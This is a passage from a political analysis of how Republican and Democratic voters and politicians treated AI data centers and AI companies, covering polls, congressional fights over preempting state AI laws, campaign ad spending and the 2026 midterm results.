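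Trump has plainly told Republicans to accept data centers. *Trump touts data centers as Republicans try to pivot* (2026) quotes him as saying in July, "You can't fight it, you have to go with it." He has also said that communities that refuse data centers will end up backward and poor.

Trump's most loyal supporters were the most likely to support a data center in their local area. Viral Trends Report (2026), a blog, reposted POLITICO's account of an early 2026 Public First poll that separated Trump voters who considered themselves "MAGA Republicans" from those who didn't. Of the MAGA group, 55% supported a local data center, compared with 38% of other Trump voters and 36% of Harris voters. On this question, Trump voters outside MAGA were much closer to Harris voters than to the MAGA group.

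A party cue would produce this pattern, but the MAGA group may also differ in other ways, such as where they live or how they feel about business. The pattern also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that conservative Republicans oppose local data centers more than moderate ones do. But the two polls divide Republicans differently, one by ideology and the other by whether they identify as MAGA, so the conservative and MAGA groups may not be the same people.

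In November 2025, The Blaze's *Big Tech's AI boom hits voters hard* argued that Republicans would be in "open revolt" if Kamala Harris had promoted data centers as eagerly as Trump, but that his support "silences the conservative grassroots". Local support for data centers among Trump voters then fell from 45% the following January to 34% in July while he was still promoting them, which is evidence against the second claim. Support might have fallen further without him, which could explain why Democrats' opinions shifted faster.

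Republicans also got other cues from their leaders. The Texas governor halted approvals for data centers, which Trump called a mistake. Talking Points Memo's *Thune Tries to Carve Out Lane for GOP on Data Centers* reports that Thune, the party's Senate leader, said companies should supply their own power and stay away from places that don't want them. Vance made the milder demand that they put power back into the grid. A Republican who opposed a local data center could therefore disagree with Trump and still agree with his governor or senator, so he didn't have to choose between his party and his opinion.

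An experiment shows the effect of a cue most clearly when it gives everyone the same message and changes only the speaker. The Rainey Center's message test in early 2026 didn't vary the speaker, but it is a useful comparison because no politician's name was attached to the message. The center told people that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, then asked whether this made them more or less supportive. Those who became more supportive outnumbered those who became less supportive by 23 points among Republicans, 22 among independents and 17 among Democrats. The message, which favored the industry, moved the parties in the same direction and by similar amounts.

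A politician's name might change that, as it did in Myrick's experiment on China but not in the later repetition. Researchers could test this for AI with real statements about technology companies. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes Hawley's warning about a "concentration of capital, information, and political power" in a handful of companies, and a statement by Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, that big tech companies have "too much power over our economy, our society, and our democracy". Researchers could show Hawley's statement to some people under his own name, to others under Warren's, and to the rest with no name. If Republicans rejected the statement only when it carried Warren's name, the agreement would depend on who they thought had made it.

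Beauchamp campaigns against data centers for Food and Water Watch, and the fight feels to him like the early days of the one over fracking, a method of extracting gas from rock. He worked on the campaign that got New York to ban fracking in 2014. He told Grist that many Republicans were "up in arms" about fracking at first. The issue turned partisan after gas lobbyists and Republican officials presented the opposition as an environmentalist attack on working-class communities, and today only five states have a ban.

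### Tax breaks, water, children and billionaires

Republican and Democratic politicians raise different complaints about data centers. According to a report by Data Center Watch, run by the AI firm 10a Labs, Republican officials often raise tax breaks and strain on the power grid, while Democrats focus on the environment and the resources the buildings consume.

Ordinary voters' objections are less divided by party. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80% of the vote, conservative residents oppose a 40,000-acre data center project because of its tax breaks and because they fear for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The Associated Press's *How Data Center Controversies Have Transformed the Midterm Elections* (2026) describes ranchers and environmentalists who both worry about drought, pollution where food grows, and the loss of farmland. In Oregon, which usually votes for Democrats,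 nearly 75% of voters oppose the tax breaks that Republican officials complain about, according to a DHM Research poll reported by VanderHart (2026).

Higher energy bills are a particularly easy complaint for Republicans and Democrats to share. In Change Research's December 2025 survey of 1,520 registered voters, 65% were very concerned about the effect of data centers on energy prices, and another 23% were somewhat concerned. A conservative who sees the higher bill as a subsidy and a progressive who sees it as profiteering would both want the company to pay.

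Worries about AI itself also offer some common ground, though the published results cover the whole public and are not broken down by party. Annenberg asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on 13 areas of life. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 63 points on privacy, 50 on children's safety online and 46 on jobs. Optimists outnumbered pessimists only on medical research. Child safety looks like the most promising subject for a coalition, as it was with social media. Paxton, the Texas Republican, has extended this concern to data centers, which voters were already angry about, saying they should be criminally liable if they power chatbots that endanger children.

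The parties' activists differ more in how they describe the companies. The Blaze connects data centers with Big Tech censorship, digital surveillance and a supposed international plan to take people's land. Conservatives similarly often complain that chatbots are "woke" and that a few technology firms use them to push progressive opinions. Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'* quotes Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against the AI industry's political influence. He attacks "unaccountable billionaires" who want a Congress that does their bidding, and says the Republican Party has "sold out to the AI industry".

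Both parties fear powerful companies, but Republicans suspect them of serving the left, while Democrats accuse them of buying influence on the right. Hawley and Warren leave those accusations out. Their statements are nearly interchangeable, except that Warren adds that the companies have hurt small businesses and crushed competition, which Hawley could also endorse. A coalition would probably have to keep its complaints this general, at least in public.

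Republicans and Democrats may also imagine different people when they hear "tech billionaires". A Democrat might think first of Musk because of his political donations, and a Republican of Zuckerberg because his company suspended Trump's account. Questions about "tech CEOs" in general can't show this difference. To learn whether the two parties share an enemy, pollsters should ask about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Musk and Altman separately. They could ask the same people again after the government quarrels with one company, as it did when it shut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. If Republicans turned against Anthropic but not against OpenAI, they would be following the president more than judging the industry.

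Republicans and Democrats also differ over who should be in charge. Cygnal found that 69% of people planning to vote Republican, but 32% of those planning to vote Democratic, thought ordinary people's common sense was better than the opinions of experts. Among the Republican voters, 33% thought experts would govern better than politicians, compared with 54% of the Democratic voters. Many supporters of AI safety rules want an independent agency of technical specialists, which the populist right could see as another elite.

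### The building and the company

Many commentators treat anger at data centers as anger at AI companies. Brookings calls the buildings a "proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself", since they are the part of AI that people can see. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) calls the disputes "proxy fights over AI, jobs, the environment" and energy. If these commentators are right, the hostility in these polls could easily turn against OpenAI or Anthropic.

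A University of Virginia experiment, reported in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), supports them. Researchers compared opinions of data centers with opinions of warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. They concluded that people judge the other facilities on their own pros and cons but use a data center to judge "the AI industry at large". Gallup's March poll also suggests that data centers have an unusually bad reputation. *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026) compares the poll's results for data centers and nuclear plants.

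Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed a YouGov survey for Harvard's Salata Institute, said that Americans judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects, "as a mix of benefits and burdens". Their views depended most on whether they thought a data center would make their community a better or worse place to live. Gallup's respondents also talked mostly about local effects, and half of those opposed mentioned resources such as water and power.

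Change Research tried to separate views of AI from views of data centers by asking its April question in two versions. One said that data centers power technologies such as AI, and the other said only that they store and process data. Mentioning AI raised opposition to building them nationally from 51% to 55% and barely changed opposition to building them locally. This seems to support Harvard's view, but many people probably associated data centers with AI by then, so the version that didn't mention AI may still have made them think of it.

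Annenberg's results are harder to dismiss. Between its survey in February and March and the one that ended in July, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%. The share of people who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years hardly changed, going from 42% to 39%, and the share who wanted more regulation stayed at about two thirds. If people were opposing data centers mainly to express their opinion of AI, that opinion should have worsened as opposition rose.

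People who used AI often were less likely than nonusers to expect it to harm the country, but almost as likely to oppose a local data center. Among those who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country and 64% opposed a local data center. Among those who had used it many times or almost every day, the figures were 29% and 60%.

The Virginia and Annenberg findings are compatible if they explain different things. Dislike of the AI industry could be why people think worse of a data center than of a warehouse, while local bills and news drove the rapid growth in opposition during 2026.

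This growth could therefore be easier to reverse than distrust of the companies. Echelon Insights' *August 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) reports that likely voters favored a ban on data centers near them by 52% to 33%, but would accept them in return for offers on electricity rates, property taxes and other matters. A company could make such an offer without changing how it trains or tests its models. People who want strict limits on frontier AI would then lose many of their allies.

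In some places, opposing the building also means opposing a particular company. A Democrat in Memphis told Change Research in 2025 that Elon Musk had chosen her city for the world's largest AI supercomputer. She could oppose the site, xAI and Musk at once. But a town that fights a developer such as Panattoni may not know which company will rent the building.

A poll about data centers is an imperfect guide to opinion about AI. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats wanted more AI regulation and 69% opposed local data centers, so at least 49% must have done both. Among Republicans, the figures were 58% and 54%, so the overlap could be as small as 12%. It is probably larger, because people who distrust the industry have reason to give both answers. Still, a candidate who finds that most Republicans in his district oppose a data center can't assume that most of them also want Washington to regulate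 OpenAI.

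## AI companies as the enemy in Congress and in the 2026 midterms

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have acted together against AI companies mainly to stop a law the companies wanted. They have found it much harder to agree on rules of their own. In the 2026 midterm campaigns, candidates of both parties attacked data centers and accused each other of serving the people who build them.

### The ban on state AI laws

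In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214, with no Democratic support. A clause in the bill would have kept states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Ynet (2026), summarizing a Politico investigation, attributes the clause to technology companies' influence in the administration. The vote is poor evidence of what Republicans thought about AI, because they were voting on the president's whole economic program.

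In the Senate, Ted Cruz championed the ban. Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed with him on a version that would last five years and spare some child safety laws, then withdrew her support. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed removing the ban altogether, and on July 1 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted to remove it. The exception was Thom Tillis of North Carolina.

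Cruz himself was among the 99, so the margin exaggerates the opposition. The Democrats needed only four Republicans to win, and once they had four, the ban's supporters had no reason to vote publicly for a ban that would fail anyway. Nobody knows how many of the 52 Republicans would have voted the same way if their votes had been decisive, but nearly all of them preferred not to be seen defending the ban.

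Republican leaders tried again that November to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, and gave up in early December. Trump then issued his order to sue states and withhold funds, which may discourage state AI laws but can't override them as an act of Congress could. The June 2026 plan to trade online safety bills for preemption hadn't produced a law by the election.

The opponents of preemption had different aims. Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians, Republican governors objected to losing authority to Washington, and Ed Markey wanted stricter regulation of the industry. Each preferred the existing state laws to a ban, so they could all support an amendment that deleted the clause. To write a national law, they would have to agree on what it should require and whether states could go further.

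### Bills that only one side sponsored

Congress has passed one narrow AI law, the Take It Down Act on sexual images, with almost no opposition, but it doesn't regulate how frontier companies train or test their models. More ambitious proposals have had sponsors from only one party.

| Measure | Main sponsors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI rules | Republican leaders | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
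| Take It Down Act | Cruz (Republican) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | Law since 2025 |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Jon Husted (Republican) | Failed to pass |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Announced in September 2026 |

The Ratepayer Protection Act should have been the easiest of these to agree on, because many Democrats shared its aim of keeping households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers require. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes it as a late attempt by Republicans in Congress to improve their standing on AI. A new law with Husted's name on it would have helped the Ohio senator answer his opponent's advertisements in a close race. Democrats therefore had an electoral reason not to help pass it, as Leicht had predicted for AI legislation in general. That doesn't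 show they caused the bill to fail, since Republicans controlled both chambers.

The Trump administration had a voluntary version, the "Ratepayer Protection Pledge". According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed it, promising not to make consumers pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their facilities need.

The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, directly targets the frontier AI companies, but its two announced sponsors are both on the left. Bannon shares their enemy, but he has no vote in Congress and wants a different remedy.

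Legislators' general views on AI are less partisan than the list of sponsors suggests. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), based on votes and public statements. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Party predicted a member's position only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Averages can hide a lot of disagreement within each party, and a member who sounds skeptical may still vote with the leadership. Still, the gap was widest on the one AI issue that candidates were campaigning on, which fits the view that campaigning ties an issue to a party.

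### Who paid for the attacks

In the first eight months of 2026, the two parties seemed equally keen to attack data centers. WYSO's *Voters are fed up with data centers*, a story from NPR, reported more than $45 million in spending on ads that mentioned them in races for governor, House and Senate. More than $22 million supported Republicans and more than $21 million supported Democrats. The Democratic spending covered more races and paid for 127 different ads, compared with 67 for Republicans.

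The parties' equal spending is somewhat misleading, because more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where Republicans were attacking each other. In the primary for governor, ads used data centers to portray the lieutenant governor, Burt Jones, as corrupt, and he lost the runoff to the billionaire Rick Jackson. Georgia accounted for about 30% of all spending, or roughly $13.5 million. That leaves at most about $11 million in Republican spending in the other states, compared with at least $18 million by Democrats.

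NPR's figures came from the advertising tracker AdImpact, whose own published count was much smaller. AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) put the total by late August at $7.6 million, 73% of it Democratic. AdImpact gives each ad at most three subjects, so an ad that mentions data centers in passing may not count. It would probably have filed some of the Georgia ads under corruption, which could explain why Republicans' share was so much lower.

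By the end of the campaign, both total spending and the Democratic share had grown greatly. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, used AdImpact data to put spending on television ads that mentioned data centers at more than $380 million, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. *The AI Election* (2026), a report by Tech Oversight Project, a group that wants Democrats to campaign against Big Tech, estimated spending on ads about AI and tech company accountability at $60 million across 136 races.

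| Source | What it counts | Amount | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdImpact | Broadcast ads with data centers as a main subject, to late August | $7.6 million | 73% Democratic, 26% Republican |
| NPR, using AdImpact | Ads mentioning data centers, January to August | More than $45 million | Nearly equal |
| Tech Oversight Project | Ads on technology companies and AI | About $60 million | Democrats only |
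| Politico, as reported by Ynet | 659 ads on data centers and 387 attacking Big Tech | More than $103 million | Not given for the total |
| Newsweek | Ads against data centers | $140 million | Democrats and their allies only |
| Associated Press, using AdImpact | Television ads mentioning data centers, whole campaign | More than $380 million | More than three to one Democratic |

These figures can't all measure the same thing. If the Associated Press is right, Democrats spent at least $285 million, twice Newsweek's number. Some of the difference may come from ads about high electricity bills that mention data centers in only one line. Ynet reported Politico's total secondhand, and it isn't clear whether it covers the data center ads as well as those attacking Big Tech. But the change since August is too large to be explained by different definitions. Republicans probably spent more in the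 autumn than in the spring and summer, while Democrats made the issue one of their main themes.

Strategists had encouraged them. Rob Flaherty, who had wanted Democrats to "monopolize" the issue, told The Atlantic that Republicans were "grabbing the wrong side of an 80–20 issue," according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

### Republicans who turned against data centers

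Many Republican candidates changed sides on data centers without waiting for Trump's permission. Tom Tiffany, the nominee for governor of Wisconsin, had called data centers "exciting new technology" and voted to speed up AI infrastructure. By August he wanted to repeal their tax incentives and was calling his opponent "Data Center David Crowley". *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes several such reversals. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had boasted that a $40 billion investment by Google made his state "the epicenter of AI development". Within a year he was demanding audits of new projects and an end to some tax breaks. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium.

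Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida, disagreed with the industry while staying loyal to Trump. In an ad, he promised to protect families from data centers that "jack up utility rates" and presented this as support for the president's ratepayer pledge, so a Republican voter could be angry about his electricity bill without feeling disloyal. Donalds told an audience in Naples that AI mattered to the country's future but that he didn't want a data center near their homes or his own.

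Trump made no such adjustment. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that he said people who wanted to live in "squalor" and "crime-infested areas" should do without data centers. House Speaker Mike Johnson was more diplomatic, saying that communities' concerns should be heard but that a broad moratorium would be dangerous.

Republican candidates did not follow a clear party cue from the president, which counts against a simple version of the pessimists' argument. But most of these Republicans asked companies to pay for their own power. A party operative told NPR that this was the most popular answer they had found. Democrats such as Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's opponent, went further and wanted to stop construction.

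Competition between the parties also pushed some Democrats toward stricter policies. Crowley had opposed a moratorium when he narrowly won his primary against a democratic socialist who demanded one. After Tiffany's attacks, he supported a moratorium and ending the sales tax exemption for data centers. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro had said he was "proud" of a $20 billion investment by Amazon. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that he imposed strict new conditions on developers soon after his Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for them. As these cases show, an industry can face tougher rules without a cross-party coalition when each party is afraid of looking friendly to it.

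### Sherrod Brown against Jon Husted

Ohio's Senate race was the clearest attempt to defeat a politician by tying him to data centers. Jon Husted had courted them as lieutenant governor before Governor Mike DeWine appointed him to JD Vance's former Senate seat in 2025. His Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, a three-term senator who lost his seat in 2024, ran ads calling Husted "the face of data centers" and blaming him for $2.5 billion in tax breaks and higher electricity bills. By late August, Brown had spent $2.4 million on broadcast ads with data centers as a main subject, more than anyone else in AdImpact's count.

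Voters had reason to believe the claim about electricity bills. An independent monitor found that data center demand had raised capacity costs, the payments that keep power plants available, by $9.3 billion in a year on the grid serving Ohio. But 12 other states share that grid, so Ohio's tax breaks can explain only part of the increase.

In August the National Republican Senatorial Committee sent the industry a one-page memo. The committee called data centers an "anchor" around Husted's neck and asked companies to pay for an advertising campaign to improve their image. Truthout's *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Begging AI Companies to Fix Public Hatred* (2026) quotes the committee's warning that campaigns could not fix "the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy". The committee predicted that if Husted lost, politicians everywhere would treat Ohio as a reason to oppose data centers.

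Build American AI, an industry nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, ordered at least $2.54 million in Ohio television ads that ran between September 7 and October 21, according to *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026), a DeSmog investigation published in Truthdig. The ads featured electricians and engineers, claimed that data centers had created more than 95,000 jobs in the state, and didn't mention either candidate. Husted avoided the subject in his own advertising and insisted in an interview that he had always held the companies accountable.

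Brown won, and Pete Maysmith, the president of the League of Conservation Voters, told Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Husted had lost because of tax breaks for data centers. That is possible, but Brown didn't need the issue to win. In 2024 he had lost by less than four points while Trump carried Ohio by eleven. In 2026, with Trump unpopular, Democrats won seats where they had been much further behind, and Brown needed a shift of only four or five points.

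The two candidates also disagreed less about electricity bills than their campaigns suggested. Brown promised to make data centers pay the full cost of their power, and Husted's bill would have made them pay for grid upgrades. Brown's ads were mostly about whom Husted had served in the past. A villain frame can defeat a politician even if he now supports much the same remedy as his opponent. That isn't encouraging for Republicans considering joining a coalition late.

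### The claim that attacking Big Tech won the election

The Democrats won decisively on November 3. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* put them at 259 House seats and 54 Senate seats while votes were still being counted, and their Senate total later reached 56. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans.

In Politico, Miller and colleagues linked the victory to Democrats' attacks on technology companies. Their examples include Hinojosa, Brown, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who made support for state AI laws central to his House campaign. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told them that the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all" where her party needed it to. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count at least 47 winning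 congressional candidates who had backed a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans.

Lists of winners can't show that the issue won any races, because in such an election most Democrats in close races were going to win whatever they talked about. Newsweek's evidence about losers has the same weakness. It reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters, but we can't tell whether this is why they lost without knowing how many of the Republicans who survived in similar districts were also boosters. Newsweek also gives its Senate figure, two of five defeated senators, as "60 percent" when it is 40%.

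The result in New Jersey's 2nd district shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a data center from other causes. Jeff Van Drew, a Republican, won the district by 17 points in 2024 but lost by three to Zack Mullock, a Democrat who attacked him over a data center in Vineland. Residents had fought the project for months. A developer called Van Drew's support for it "critical", and the developer's investors donated to him. Mullock did best in the county where the data center is, but he isn't sure how much it mattered. Voters mostly asked him whether he would be a decent human being, then about the cost of living. Many also complained about the war in Iran.

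### What the exit polls can show

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Ynet reports the sum, 56%, as the share of voters influenced by AI and data centers, but the question was only about data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that over half of voters considered data centers a major factor. The big networks have long shared an exit poll, so NBC and CBS may be reporting the same result.

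Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which only 3% of voters named data centers as the country's most important issue. The two results are compatible because a person can call several issues "major" but name only one as the most important. Reason argues that anger about data centers also adds to concern about the cost of living, the top issue in the same poll. That is plausible, but it makes the effect harder to measure, since people worry about prices for many other reasons.

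CBS also reported that most voters who opposed local data centers backed Democrats, but this would happen even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. Suppose 100 people vote, 55 for Democrats and 45 for Republicans, and none of them considers data centers when choosing. If 85% of the Democratic voters and 65% of the Republican voters oppose a local data center, then 76 of the 100 oppose one, the same share as in the exit poll. About 47 of those 76, or 62%, would have voted Democratic.

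CBS found that most Republicans shared Democrats' opposition to having a new data center in their area, but most of them still voted for Republican candidates. The woman from Hood County who promised that her community would "break rank" was therefore not speaking for Republicans in general. The Economist's analysis suggested that people who live very close to a data center may be the exception.

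The survey described in Talking Points Memo is better evidence that the issue helped Democrats a little. Researchers interviewed 1,000 adults in August and found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. The link therefore can't be explained just by Democrats disliking data centers more. But something else, such as a recent loss of faith in Trump, could have led people both to oppose data centers and to plan to vote Democratic. The survey also measured only how people planned to vote, about three months before the election.

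Asked why they opposed data centers, 28% of all respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% utility bills. If data centers were a winning issue for Democrats, the issue was mostly not about AI companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Voters may now trust one party more on data centers, however. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a Hart Research poll for Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas. In May the Rainey Center had found the parties tied on this question. Climate Power wanted this result and surveyed different voters, so the real change is probably smaller. If even half of it is real, a single campaign season did much to tie the cause to one party.

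### Races in which both candidates attacked data centers

If attacking data centers was what won votes, it should have mattered less where both candidates did it. Five races allow a rough comparison.

| Race | Democrat | Republican | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin governor | Crowley came to support a moratorium | Tiffany wanted to end tax incentives | Democrat |
| Pennsylvania governor | Shapiro imposed strict conditions | Garrity attacked his earlier support | Democrat |
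| Texas governor | Hinojosa promised a moratorium | Abbott paused new permits | Democrat |
| Florida governor | David Jolly wanted a moratorium | Donalds promised to protect ratepayers | Republican |
| Michigan's 7th House district | William Lawrence wanted a moratorium | Tom Barrett advertised his vote against subsidies | Democrat |

Democrats won four of the five, much as they did elsewhere, and the candidate with the tougher position didn't always win. Jolly lost in Florida despite supporting a moratorium. In Texas, Abbott changed his mind and still lost, perhaps because the change came late and looked insincere. Hinojosa said Abbott's pause existed "in name only", and the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits.

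Other evidence suggests the attacks achieved little. Reason cites an analyst who found, in a post on X, that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason argues that Democrats couldn't stand out because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Or Democrats may have used the issue most in difficult districts, where they would have done worse anyway. Before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly.

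Primaries are a better test in one respect, because party loyalty can't decide them. Jones lost in Georgia after millions of dollars in ads linked him to data centers. In Michigan, Lawrence beat two better-connected Democrats. Both results are consistent with an effect on votes, although the Georgia ads also accused Jones of corruption, and his opponent was very rich.

The local ballot measures are the strongest evidence of agreement between left and right. Voters approved 40 of 41 restrictions on data centers, according to The New Republic. Slade and colleagues use a longer list, on which 44 of 47 passed, and calculate that 77% of the roughly 266,000 people who voted on them favored restrictions. Majorities of that size usually need support from both parties. These places were not typical, because residents had cared enough to put the question on the ballot. But Americans agreed about data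 centers on the same day, and often on the same ballot, that they divided by party over candidates for office.

### After the election

Democrats who had campaigned against technology companies now wanted to use their new power in Congress. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said the new House majority must make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Markey joked that the companies would need to plant forests to supply paper for all the subpoenas. Both men belong to the party's left, and neither will decide which bills reach the floor.

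Other Democrats have reasons to be gentler. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, argued earlier in the year that the party should "reset" its relationship with the technology sector. After the election its leader, Adam Kovacevich, said that AI and data centers had been low priorities for voters. He is probably right, though the group's members benefit if Democrats believe him. Tech Oversight Project had warned before the vote that returning to Silicon Valley fundraisers would betray the promises Democrats had made.

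OpenAI quickly reached out to the winners. Two days after the election, it published commitments to the communities where it builds and asked governments for "clear rules". Chris Lehane also wrote a letter that invoked Franklin Roosevelt and urged future Democratic presidential candidates to give people more control by helping them use AI. An industry that had been moving toward Republicans would not normally respond to an attack by Democrats this way. This outreach fits the simpler rule that companies court whoever is about to hold power, as tobacco companies once did in Washington.

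Trump, the industry's protector, continued to promote data centers. Days after the election he again gave the industry orders, threatening to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas.

The states may act first. Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor in races the Associated Press had called supported stronger regulation of data centers or restrictions on them, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Crowley said he was considering rules that would require developers to disclose their water and energy use and win a community's support before building. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that moratoriums would cost towns tax revenue. None of these proposals would restrict what a company does with a model once it has the computing power.

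Supporters of regulation will mostly need Congress for that, and despite the Democrats' landslide, they will still need Republican votes there. Democrats have 56 senators and need four more votes to end debate on an ordinary bill. If Trump vetoes it, overriding him takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which means winning over 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Some of those Republicans will have just won races in which Democrats called them puppets of Big Tech.
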